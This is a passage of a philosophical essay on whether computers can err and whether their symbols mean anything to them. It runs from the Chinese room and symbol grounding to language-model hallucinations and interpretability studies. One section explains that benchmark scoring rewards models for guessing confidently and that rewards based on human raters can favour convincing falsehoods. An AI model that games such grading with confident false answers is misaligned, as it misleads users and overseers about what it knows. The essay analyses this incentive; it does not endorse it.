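Fetzer wouldn't require this of every mind, since he reserves the criticism of signs for the highest kind. A simple machine can meet Bickhard's requirement. Some heating controllers check whether the room gets warmer after the boiler comes on, and report a fault if it doesn't. In a doctoral thesis, Aguilera argues that artefacts we have no good reason to credit with minds also meet the criteria that Dretske, Fodor and others use to separate computational agents with minds from those without. Judging by the heating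 controller, the same is true of error detection. This argument depends on the assumption that the artefact has no mind, which would beg the question against Rapaport if the artefact were an advanced robot. But few people on either side would say that a heating controller has a mind. If it can make mistakes in a minimal sense, the weak point in Fetzer's argument is the third step, that anything that uses signs has a mind.

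### Does training set a standard?

A neural network has no evolutionary ancestors, but its training shapes it in a somewhat similar way. An algorithm compares the network's outputs with targets and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference. States that help to produce good outputs become established for that reason. If Dretske and Millikan are right about animals, these states can have functions, which engineers usually don't know until they investigate. This partly answers Kripke's point about machines, because the network's history, and not just somebody's intention, makes some of its outputs count as failures.

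But training also brings back the disjunction problem. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. It then labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. We could say that it mistook the husky for a wolf, or that it had learned to detect snow and did so correctly. Its training doesn't settle which description is right, since detecting either wolves or snow would have produced the same score. The labels referred to wolves, but people had supplied them. Photographs of wolves on grass and huskies in snow would have helped, much as having several ways to detect a thing helps in Dretske's theory.

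What counts as a mistake for a language model depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word (or part of a word) in existing texts. If many people write that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a model that says so may be predicting well, even though the statement is false. In later stages, developers reward the model for good answers. If the reward depends on checking the answer, as it can with mathematics problems, a false answer falls short of the standard, but if it depends on what human raters like, a convincing falsehood can meet the standard.

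The fact that people choose these rewards doesn't make the errors theirs. People also choose what a guide dog should learn, but a guide dog that mistakes a ditch for a path has made its own mistake. The comparison is imperfect, because the dog could make mistakes before anyone trained it. Bickhard's requirement is harder to meet. The algorithm that measures the error during training is not part of the network, and people normally use the finished model without it. To detect its own errors, the model needs to have learned a way to check for them.

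### False answers by language models

Language models sometimes give confident but false answers, usually called "hallucinations". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons, the first of which is statistical. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

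The second reason is grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect *p* points from guessing and zero from declining, so it should guess whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 per cent, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with an even chance of being right loses 1 point on average.

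If a model's false answers are guesses, they may not be mistakes in Fetzer's sense. A student who writes a random date in an exam may give a wrong answer, but doesn't take that date to be the right one. A model that guesses in this way makes an error of conclusion without mis-taking anything. Its false answers are therefore weak evidence that it can make mistakes, even if we set aside Fetzer's doubts about its marks.

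A model can decline to answer when it is uncertain instead of guessing. If it usually declines, then when it gives a false answer, it is more likely that something inside it treated that answer as known. A cautious model's rare false answers are therefore better candidates for mistakes than the frequent ones of a model that guesses freely.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes such a mechanism in an older model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, one group of internal features leads the model to say that it doesn't know. Features that respond to familiar people and things suppress this group. The name Michael Jordan activates these features, and the model answers that he played basketball, but it declines to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented name that doesn't activate them. When the researchers artificially activated the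 features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess. The model can make a similar mistake without interference. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it recognised his name but gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write.

The Karpathy answer looks a lot like a mistake in Fetzer's sense. A state that normally occurs when the model has the information to answer a question occurred when it didn't, and the model answered as if it did. The state also explains why the model answered this question and declined others, which a random guess would not. But if the state misrepresents anything, it misrepresents how much information the model has, not Karpathy himself. Fetzer could say that these features are only more marks, but the researchers learned what the features do by changing them and seeing how the answers changed, and a biologist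 could use the same method to find out what a state in a frog's brain is for.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether 14 models could correct their own errors by putting identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The models often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own answer. This "blind spot", as Tsui calls it, had an average rate of 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3 per cent, so the models could evidently recognise most of these errors but needed a prompt to correct them. Tsui's explanation is that the human examples in training data rarely show someone correcting an error halfway through, whereas models trained with rewards for correct results get practice in doing so.

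*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes an experiment that placed an unrelated word, such as "bread", in a Claude model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said that it was an accident, possibly just because the word didn't fit the surrounding text. But when Lindsey also inserted a pattern of activity for "bread" into the model's processing before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say that it had meant it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal states. This ability was unreliable, and it only helps a model detect that it said something it hadn't been about to say, not that what it meant to say was false.

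A model often needs outside evidence for that, which it can get when it works as an agent. Suppose a programming agent takes a list to be in alphabetical order when it isn't, and writes a search function that relies on the order. It runs a test, which fails, so it inspects the list, finds the names out of order and adds a step to sort them. The agent treated the list as sorted when it wasn't, its action failed for that reason, and the failure led it to treat the list differently. This example has the features that made the toad a better example than the frog. Fetzer can still maintain that the list and the test result mean nothing to the agent, but he can't support this by saying that computers don't make mistakes, because the example calls that claim into question.

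## Whether the meaning belongs to the machine or to its users

A programming agent that finds its list out of order works with marks like "sorted" and "failed". People gave those words their meanings, so perhaps the agent's marks mean something only to people. Philosophers call a state's meaning *derived* if someone else assigns it, and *original* if the state means something to the system that has it. A road map has derived meaning, while a driver's belief that the next left leads to the station has original meaning. Searle thinks that when we say an automatic door "knows" when to open, we are extending our own purposes to a tool. He uses the Chinese room to argue that running a program can never give a machine more than derived meaning.

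### The Chinese room

Searle aimed the argument at programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate the hamburger, such a program can use general information about restaurants to answer "no", although the story doesn't say so.

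Searle imagines carrying out the program himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English that tell him which characters to hand back, based only on the shapes of the characters he receives. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call what he hands back answers. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Eventually his answers in both languages look like a native speaker's. But he understands only the English, even though he does everything a computer running the program would do with the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

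Searle is more cautious about strong AI's other claim, that the program explains how people understand stories. He says he hasn't shown this to be false, only that nobody has given a reason to believe it.

Searle later put the argument in a shorter form that doesn't need the room:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not sufficient for it.
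4. So no program is sufficient for a mind.

In his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle calls it a simple logical truth that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it, which is the third premise. Even if the first half of the premise is a logical truth, the second isn't. The idea of moving molecules is different from the idea of heat, yet enough molecular motion is sufficient for heat. The premise therefore still needs the support of the Chinese room argument.

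In first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", syntax is sufficient for something semantic. A formula is provable if one can derive it by formal rules, and valid if it is true under every interpretation. The provable formulas are exactly the valid ones. Ellerman (1995), in *The Semantics Differentiation of Minds and Machines*, uses this result to support Searle. He says that provability and validity are still different notions, so a computer could match human behaviour perfectly without doing what a mind does. Because he sets no limit on what computers can achieve, the theorems that AI systems now prove are not evidence against him.

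A defender of strong AI could answer that the formal rules are enough because every provable formula is valid. But validity is a special case, because a valid formula is true whatever its marks stand for, so no interpretation has to be singled out as the right one. Something does have to determine what the Chinese word for "hamburger" stands for.

Fetzer agrees with Searle about the Chinese room. Setzer quotes Fetzer as writing that "syntax processing alone does not appear sufficient to mentality". Searle attributes understanding to the brain's causal powers but doesn't explain how they produce meaning. Fetzer's answer is that the man in the room lacks the ground relation, which for words consists of habits. An English speaker who reads "hamburger" on a menu might order one, avoid it or ask what is in it. The man in the room can respond to the Chinese word only by handing out more characters.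 A machine that acquired such habits would escape this objection.

### The man, the system and the virtual mind

Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese. According to the *systems reply*, he is only part of a larger system that includes the rules, the stores of characters and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of this and do the calculations in his head, even outdoors. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger.

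Searle also finds it incredible that adding some paper could make a man who doesn't understand Chinese part of something that does. In a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he wrote that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett quoted this in The New York Review of Books and replied that nobody had claimed they did. The systems reply is about what the whole system can do, and doesn't require the man himself to gain any new ability.

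The memorising argument assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of that person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports Jack Copeland's objection that parts of our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. If he is right about the brain, a system inside a person can do things that the person can't.

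According to the *virtual mind* reply, running the program might create a separate agent that understands Chinese even if the whole system doesn't, much as running a video game creates characters that are distinct from the console. The philosopher David Cole points out that a full conversation in Chinese would include questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", and the answers wouldn't be about Searle's height or his breakfast. Cole also imagines a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language, where each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If there are minds here at all, there seem to be two, so neither can be identical with the one system that runs both.

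John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, regarded this as ordinary computing practice. In a draft *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), he observes that computers constantly run interpreters, programs that carry out the steps of other programs. A man who had memorised the rules would be doing the same. McCarthy calls the man's usual personality Man1 and the personality of the process he carries out Man2, and says that only Man2 knows Chinese.

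Searle had already considered two subsystems in one man. He replied that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He added that the only reason to believe in a second understander is that it gives convincing answers, and the dispute is over whether convincing answers are enough. The physicist Roger Penrose considers a version in which the people of India do the processing, and finds it implausible that their work could produce a disembodied understanding that affects none of their minds.

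Searle is right that good answers don't prove that Man2 exists. Sherlock Holmes has memories that Arthur Conan Doyle didn't have, but he wasn't a second mind in Doyle's head. The comparison is imperfect, since Doyle understood the lines he wrote for Holmes, and nobody writes the room's answers in advance. But the Chinese room is an argument against strong AI, so Searle has to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and the man's ignorance doesn't show this. When Searle says that the Chinese subsystem knows only about squiggles, he is describing what the man knows and assuming that nothing else knows more.

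The program's scale also makes the man in the room a poor guide to whether the process would involve understanding. Dennett noted that Searle's imaginary program would have to be many orders of magnitude larger than any yet written. A present-day language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, typically does about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word. At one operation per second, a man would need more than six thousand years to produce each one. People who feel certain that the process wouldn't involve understanding are usually picturing someone who looks up shapes in a book, which leaves out nearly everything the program does. The program's scale doesn't show that the process would involve understanding, however.

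### Does a machine compute without an interpreter?

Searle and Fetzer both later made a stronger claim. In *Thinking and computing*, Fetzer holds that computers without their human users are incapable even of computation, "properly construed". On this view, a computer is a special kind of sign that helps people to compute, and it solves problems only because they interpret what it does as solving problems. A tax computer left to itself therefore doesn't add, let alone understand income.

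Searle argues for a similar conclusion in his 1990 address. Turing defined computation in terms of operations on marks like 0 and 1, but nobody who opens a computer finds any 0s or 1s. The definition requires only something we can treat as 0s and 1s, such as voltages, water pipes, trained pigeons or an arrangement of cats, mice and cheese. We can also make carburettors from different materials, but a carburettor must have a particular physical effect, which limits the materials we can use. Searle concludes that syntax is "not intrinsic to physics". Objects in nature might be shaped like chairs, but they function as chairs only for someone who uses or regards them that way, and he thinks the same is true of computers.

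Searle presents this as a separate argument from the Chinese room, where he assumed that a computer at least has syntax. It also affects Fetzer's earlier argument that computers manipulate marks that stand for nothing to them, because if Searle is right, a computer has no marks of its own, only physical states that people treat as marks.

Ellerman shows how much can depend on the interpretation. A very simple Turing machine finds a row of 1s on its tape, adds another 1 at the end and stops. If a row of four 1s stands for the number 3, a row of five for 4, and so on, the machine adds one to any number. But we could exchange the meanings of two of the rows:

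| Number of 1s on the tape | Usual reading | Exchanged reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |

Now the machine turns 3 into 5, 5 into 4, and 4 into 6. It follows the same instructions as before, so Ellerman concludes that the machine by itself computes neither function.

Searle's own example is more extreme. He says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. This is easier to answer, because a program also determines what would happen if the user pressed a different key, whereas a pattern that someone picks out in a wall need not have anything to do with keys. Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. Stufflebeam proposes one in *What Makes Something A (Digital) Computer?*, where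 he argues that a real computer carries out a function when it turns inputs into outputs. When he drops his cat Sophie, by contrast, her fall fits the formula gt²/2 without her having to calculate anything. But Stufflebeam grants that all computational interpretations are relative to an observer, which is the part of Searle's argument that Ellerman's example supports.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini rejects that part too. In *Physical Computation* (2015), he defines a computing system without reference to meaning, as a mechanism whose function is to transform its states by a rule that depends only on certain differences between them. In a digital chip, the relevant difference is between high and low voltages, and the circuits themselves maintain it. They correct small drifts in voltage, and later circuits respond differently to high and low voltages. All of this would continue if everyone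 forgot what the chip was for.

Piccinini can say that Ellerman's machine computes something without our help, because it lengthens a row of 1s by one, whatever numbers the rows stand for. So Fetzer's later claim that computers alone don't compute is probably too strong. But Piccinini's account doesn't refute Fetzer's earlier claim, because a machine can have marks of its own that mean nothing to it.

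A chip has its function only because people want something from it, but wanting a chip to do something is different from interpreting its states, and selection or training might supply functions where nobody had a purpose in mind. A harder problem is that a device may allow more than one way of sorting its states. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, says that very simple devices implement quite different automata at the same time. Suppose a gate uses low, medium and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only "high" counts as 1, it is an AND gate. If "medium" counts as 1 as well, it is an OR gate. The two descriptions differ in which voltages count as the same mark, not only in what the marks mean. Piccinini could respond by looking at the next component in the machine. If that component responds to medium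 and low voltages in the same way, the machine sorts them together, whatever an observer prefers. But a gate with nothing connected to it may have no single correct description.

Shagrir thinks that being a computer is partly a matter of perspective. He also thinks that people gave the states of the chess program Deep Junior their meaning, and could have given them a very different one. But he points out that even if it takes an observer to describe a brain as a computer, it doesn't follow that what the brain *represents* depends on an observer. Likewise, a driverless car's control system may count as computing only from a certain perspective, but its internal state for a red light could be about the light whether or not anybody takes that perspective.

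A recent version of the argument is about consciousness. Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description". Physical processes are continuous, and he thinks that only an active agent with experiences can divide them into a finite set of meaningful states. If so, computation presupposes experience and can't be what produces it. (PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports his statement that these are not his employer's views.)

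Much depends on the word "meaningful", because finite sets of states existed in nature long before mapmakers did. Living cells match each of 64 triplets of DNA bases with one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal, and presumably did so for billions of years before anything had experiences. Lerchner could reply that this is chemistry, not computation, because the triplets mean nothing to the cell. But then the mapmaker supplies only the meaning, not the division into states, and the question is still whether only a conscious being can supply meaning.

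### Codebreaking

If people don't have to supply the meaning of symbols, the symbols' structure might supply it. Searle denied that it could in *Scientific American* in January 1990. He imagined that the man in the Chinese room decides the symbols stand for chess moves, while someone looking through the window takes them for stock-market predictions. He wrote that there was no limit to the number of interpretations.

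McCarthy replied that this is an empirical claim, and that experience with codes shows it is false for texts of any substantial length. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter stands for another letter. There are 26! possible keys (about 4 × 10²⁶), so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits (log₂(26!)). A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), but English is so redundant that McCarthy puts the actual figure at about one bit. The remaining 3.7 bits per letter help to rule out wrong keys, so after about 24 letters (88/3.7) we should expect only one key to produce readable English. McCarthy's figure is about 20 letters, and he thinks Chinese would surely need no more than a few hundred characters.

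McCarthy argues that rival meanings fail in much the same way. Suppose someone decides that the Chinese character for "dog" means IBM, and finds meanings for the other characters that turn the first sentence into a stock-market prediction. The next time "dog" appears, it has to mean IBM again, and the first sentence has already fixed the meanings of some of the characters around it, so the alternative soon breaks down. McCarthy admits that one could always invent a language in which the whole conversation was a prediction. But its rules would almost certainly be as long as the text and would grow with the conversation, so nobody could learn it.

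McCarthy also applies the argument to a robot, or to the program in the room. Suppose a scientist observes its internal states, interprets some as beliefs and goals, and can explain its behaviour by assuming that it does what it believes will achieve its goals. If the behaviour is varied enough, McCarthy thinks a substantially different interpretation is about as unlikely to work as all the air in a room is to collect at one end. He considers it optional to say the system "really has" these beliefs, since we have no better basis for ascribing beliefs to each other.

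This is a good reply to Searle's example. Nobody could turn a page of Chinese conversation into a plausible stock-market report by choosing new meanings for the words. But codebreakers know what English looks like, and scholars who decipher a dead language know a great deal about the world. Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, is an example. Alice Kober found patterns in its word endings without knowing how any sign sounded. Michael Ventris built on her work and made his breakthrough in 1952, when he guessed that some of the words were names of Cretan towns, such as Knossos. The sounds he obtained this way allowed many other words to be read as Greek. Ventris relied heavily on the structure of the text, but he also needed the names of Cretan towns and a language that scholars could already read.

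McCarthy guesses that a linguist with only a Chinese novel could puzzle out most of the words in a year or two. If the man in the room did the same, he would begin to understand Chinese, but he would be using what he knows about people, meals and conversations, not just following the rules. The codebreaking argument therefore shows what an informed observer can discover about the marks. It doesn't show that a system with no knowledge of the world could discover the same thing, or that the marks already have that meaning for the system.

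### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman identified a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not what the parts or the relations are like in themselves. Newman replied that we would then know only how many things there are. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so any collection with the right number of members has relations that give it the required structure.

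The same problem arises for marks. Suppose a machine contains the marks *p*, *q* and *r*, along with a mark *L* that relates them: *p L q*, *q L r* and *p L r*. Here are three ways to interpret them:

| Mark | Cities | Animals | Shuffled cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Oslo | an elephant | Berlin |
| *q* | Berlin | a horse | Rome |
| *r* | Rome | a dog | Oslo |
| *L* | is north of | is heavier than | is north\* of |

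One city is north\* of another if the first is north of the second after we replace Berlin with Oslo, Rome with Berlin, and Oslo with Rome. Berlin is north\* of Rome because Oslo is north of Berlin, Rome is north\* of Oslo because Berlin is north of Rome, and Berlin is north\* of Oslo because Oslo is north of Rome. The machine's three sentences are true on all three readings.

McCarthy's method would soon eliminate the animals. If the machine has another mark that applies only to *q*, we might read it as "is in Germany" or as "has hooves", but after a few hundred more marks we will run out of suitable features of animals. The method would never eliminate the shuffled cities, because whenever the machine acquires a new mark, we can make the same replacements before we check it. Whatever is true on the first reading is therefore true on the shuffled one. Hilary Putnam used permutations like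 this to argue that even the truth of everything we say wouldn't settle what our words refer to. McCarthy's point about the length of the rules doesn't help much, because the replacement rule stays the same length however long the text becomes.

An obvious objection is that "north\*" is a ridiculous relation. David Lewis held that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that words tend to refer to the natural ones. If he is right, *L* means "north". But his answer relies on something beyond the structure of the marks, since no pattern among them makes north more natural than north\*. An observer can reasonably prefer the simpler reading, as scientists prefer simpler theories. For the marks to mean "north" to the machine, though, something about the machine or its relation to the cities has to favour that reading. One suggestion is to give the machine cameras and a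 body.

Rapaport holds that *p*'s meaning to the machine is its place in the structure, so he has to accept that *p* means the same thing to a machine that guides people to Oslo as to one that weighs elephants, as long as their internal structures match. However, Fetzer can't use Newman's objection to separate minds from machines, because it applies equally to the structure of a brain. People can think about Oslo, so something besides internal structure must help to determine what they are thinking about. The objection gives no reason to believe that a machine couldn't have this further factor too.

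### Translation without a dictionary

Recent work on AI models offers a new test of how much structure can do. Many models represent both single words and whole texts as vectors, or lists of numbers, and give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. But different models produce very different numbers for the same sentence. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang, Vitaly Shmatikov and John Morris trained a system to translate vectors from one model's space into another's without being told which vectors came from the same text.

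Its training imposed three requirements instead. The translated vectors had to resemble the second model's, translating a vector there and back had to return roughly the original, and vectors that were close together before translation had to stay close afterwards. For the best pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct vectors, where 1 means two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Jha and colleagues also matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors with their counterparts without error.

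Each model already has its own relations, the angles between its vectors, so this matching isn't the trivial kind Newman described, where he could choose any relation that made a collection fit. The result supports McCarthy's view that there may be essentially one good way to match two structures if they are rich enough.

A successful translation between two models' vector spaces doesn't show what either model's vectors are about. If we shuffled our interpretation of the vectors in one space, the translation would carry the shuffled interpretation over to the other. Similarly, someone who reads neither Chinese nor Korean can't learn what a hamburger is from a perfect Chinese–Korean dictionary. The models had also learned from texts that people wrote about the same world, which may be why their spaces are alike.

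The vectors also fit poorly with the idea that a machine's marks mean only what somebody assigns to them. Programmers decide that a variable in a tax program stands for income, but nobody decided what any of these vectors would stand for. If they mean anything, it is because training on texts that people wrote shaped them, so their meaning might still be derived, though less directly.

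## How a symbol gets connected to its object

In Fetzer's diagram of a computer, nothing connects a mark to the thing it should stand for. The vectors in a language model seem to have the same gap. Training on texts relates each vector to the others, but that alone does not connect it to a dog or a hamburger. One obvious remedy is to give the machine senses and limbs, which Searle had already heard suggested when he published the Chinese room argument.

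### A camera for the Chinese room

Schank's program had only processed stories about hamburgers, so its defenders proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, and arms and legs that the program controls. Searle called this the *robot reply*. The robot would do something very much like seeing, walking and eating, and could both find a hamburger and answer questions about one.

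Searle answers by moving the room into the robot. In the passage Lee quotes in *The Robot Reply*, some of the Chinese characters that reach the man come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors in the robot's legs. The man doesn't know this and matches shapes as before, so Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states, meaning states directed at things in the world. Searle also thought the reply conceded that understanding isn't only a matter of manipulating symbols, since the reply makes understanding depend on causal connections with the world.

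In his 1980 commentary on Searle's article, Fodor agreed about the causal connections. But he thought the example showed only that a connection running through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad found another difficulty for Searle. The man can carry out every step of a program by following instructions, but he can't do a camera's work that way. A camera turns light into a signal, and calculating what a camera would do doesn't convert any light. If the camera does this work for him, the man is only part of the robot, and his ignorance is evidence only about that part. If he does it himself by looking through the robot's eyes, he will see a hamburger whenever a certain character arrives, and he may well learn what the character means.

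This makes the robot reply harder to dismiss than the systems reply. But the camera's output still reaches the program as numbers, and someone has to explain how more numbers could help the mark for "hamburger" mean hamburgers.

### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad gave the problem its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how the symbols in a machine, by which he meant marks, could mean something to the machine itself and not only to the people who read them. His example is someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. A person who already speaks another language might eventually manage it, as codebreakers do. A person with no first language would keep looking up one string of characters and finding another, which Harnad called a merry-go-round, and would never learn what any of them meant.

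Harnad's solution starts with *iconic representations*, internal versions of the patterns that objects project onto the senses. These let a system judge how alike two things look. *Categorical representations*, the next layer, keep only the features that reliably distinguish, say, horses from everything else, so the system can sort things into kinds. Elementary symbols are the names of these kinds. Once a system can pick out horses and stripes, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. Harnad expected neural networks to find the features and a symbolic system to combine the names.

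Harnad (2023) reports in the blog post *Vector Grounding* that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the rest of a dictionary. Most words could therefore get their meaning from other words, but those 1,000 need some other source. "Red" is a likely example, since Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, finds that his university students can't say what it means, although small children can pick out red things.

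Harnad's proposal explains what the reader of the dictionary lacks, but it is less clear how much sorting is enough for meaning. A machine can separate ripe tomatoes from green ones and print "ripe" on the box. It has a sensory category with a name attached, yet few people would say that it means anything by the word. Harnad sets a much higher standard. He would be ready to believe that a robot meant what it said if nobody could tell its behaviour from a person's over a lifetime.

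Harnad's "grounding" differs from Peirce's "ground". For Peirce, a sign's ground is the respect in which it stands for its object. A card in a paint shop, for example, stands for the paint in respect of its colour, not its size or smell. For Harnad, a word is grounded when the system using it can recognise and handle the things it refers to. A robot could match every card with the right tin by reading the code on the back. It would have a working connection between card and paint, but it wouldn't be taking the card as a sign in respect of colour. Fetzer's grounding relation is closer to Harnad's because both connect a sign to its object, though Harnad specifically requires the system to be able to recognise and handle that object.

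Peirce's vocabulary fits Harnad's solution quite well. Iconic representations are icons, categorical representations are partly indices because objects produce them, and names are symbols that depend on both.

In *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018), Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues argue that Harnad started from the wrong notion of a symbol. He took the tokens in Newell and Simon's systems as his symbols and asked how to connect them to the world. For Peirce, a symbol already involves a sign, an object and an interpretant, so a token without a meaning is not yet a symbol. Taniguchi and colleagues also object that Harnad ignored how meanings vary between communities and change over time. They would rather ask how a robot could learn a community's signs, and help to change them, by interacting with people and things. Their approach better describes how children learn.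 But when someone asks such a robot for a cup, something inside it still has to connect the word with cups, so a smaller version of Harnad's question remains.

### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised the same worry about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

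In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to manage small talk. But if the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, or called for help against a bear with only some sticks to hand, they expected it to fail, because it had never connected "coconut" or "stick" with any object. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and its replies were useless.

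That prediction now looks wrong, because current models give workable advice about catapults and bears. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) therefore presents a version in which the islanders might never notice the change. In this version, conversation can neither refute nor support the argument, which rests on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing to the octopus.

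Coelho Mollo and Millière also reject the sharp separation between form and meaning. "Veni, vidi, vici" puts three events in the order they happened, and speakers tend to put words for closely related things next to each other. Peirce would have called these features iconic. More generally, people write about a world they deal with, so their texts carry a lot of information about it.

The rings of a tree carry information about past rainfall, though, and nobody thinks they mean anything to the tree. Bender and Koller can likewise grant that the information is in the text and still deny that it is information *for the model*. A more serious problem for their argument is that it concerned systems that learn from form alone, while the models people talk to today have also been trained on human judgements, and often on images or the results of running code. Whether this further training gives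 a model's vectors an object is a separate question.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière call it the *vector grounding problem*. How can vectors, which a model transforms purely by their numerical values, refer to things in the world without depending on anybody's interpretation? They think the discussion has run together five relations, which they illustrate with a representation of the word "dog":

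| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | sensory representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | the meaning that two speakers settle on in conversation |
| Epistemic | a store of facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four only connect representations to other representations. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may come entirely from their role in inferences. Their rejection of sensorimotor grounding is surprising, since it was Harnad's solution. But if a model links its vector for "dog" to a vector from a camera, we can still ask what makes the camera's vector about dogs.

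Harnad replied that by direct grounding he means the capacity to recognise and manipulate dogs themselves, not a link between two things in the head. He is right that the table makes his view sound more inward than it is. But this capacity also needs explaining. A robot that fetches dogs uses internal states to do so, and we still need to know what makes those states about dogs rather than, for example, dog-shaped patches of light.

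Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, in which a state's function determines what counts as an error. For example, some cells in the brain's visual areas have the function of detecting edges, and they make an error when they fire in response to Kanizsa's triangle, an illusion in which people see edges that aren't on the page. In the final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they give two conditions for referential grounding. A state must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

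A language model gets its information about dogs from other people, but most people get their information about enriched uranium the same way, and their thoughts are still about uranium. Harnad would answer that these people learned "uranium" through words like "metal" and "heavy", which they could connect to things they had seen and lifted. Even a person blind from birth understands talk of colours through their own experiences. A text-only model has no words connected to experience in this way, so each of its words depends only on other words.

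They disagree about whether each user of a word needs some direct contact with the world, or only the community as a whole does. Putnam pointed out that he could talk about elms, although he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, because other people could tell them apart. His example shows that a speaker can borrow the reference of one word, but not that a speaker could borrow the reference of every word at once. No human example could show that, because everyone who borrows a word has had direct contact with some things.

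For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training that comes after next-word prediction. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Through training on these preferences, the internal states that help a model produce true answers would acquire the function of tracking the facts. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd if a relatively minor procedure determined whether a model's outputs had meaning, when the model could already do most of the impressive things beforehand. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether an output means anything doesn't depend on how impressive it is, since simple animals have meaningful states and a complicated system could lack them.

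Their reply is reasonable, but the argument has another difficulty. The true answer to a question is nearly always the one given in reliable texts. Training that rewards true answers will therefore favour a state that tracks dogs about as much as one that tracks what careful writers say about dogs. It would favour the first over the second only if it included many questions on which good sources are wrong and the judges know the right answer.

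Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasize history, so they treat a chance duplicate of a trained model much as Konderak treated the exact copy of a person. The duplicate's states would refer to nothing at first, although it would give the same answers as the original. On their theory, tests of what a model does cannot by themselves settle whether its states have an object, because that also depends on how the model came to have those states.

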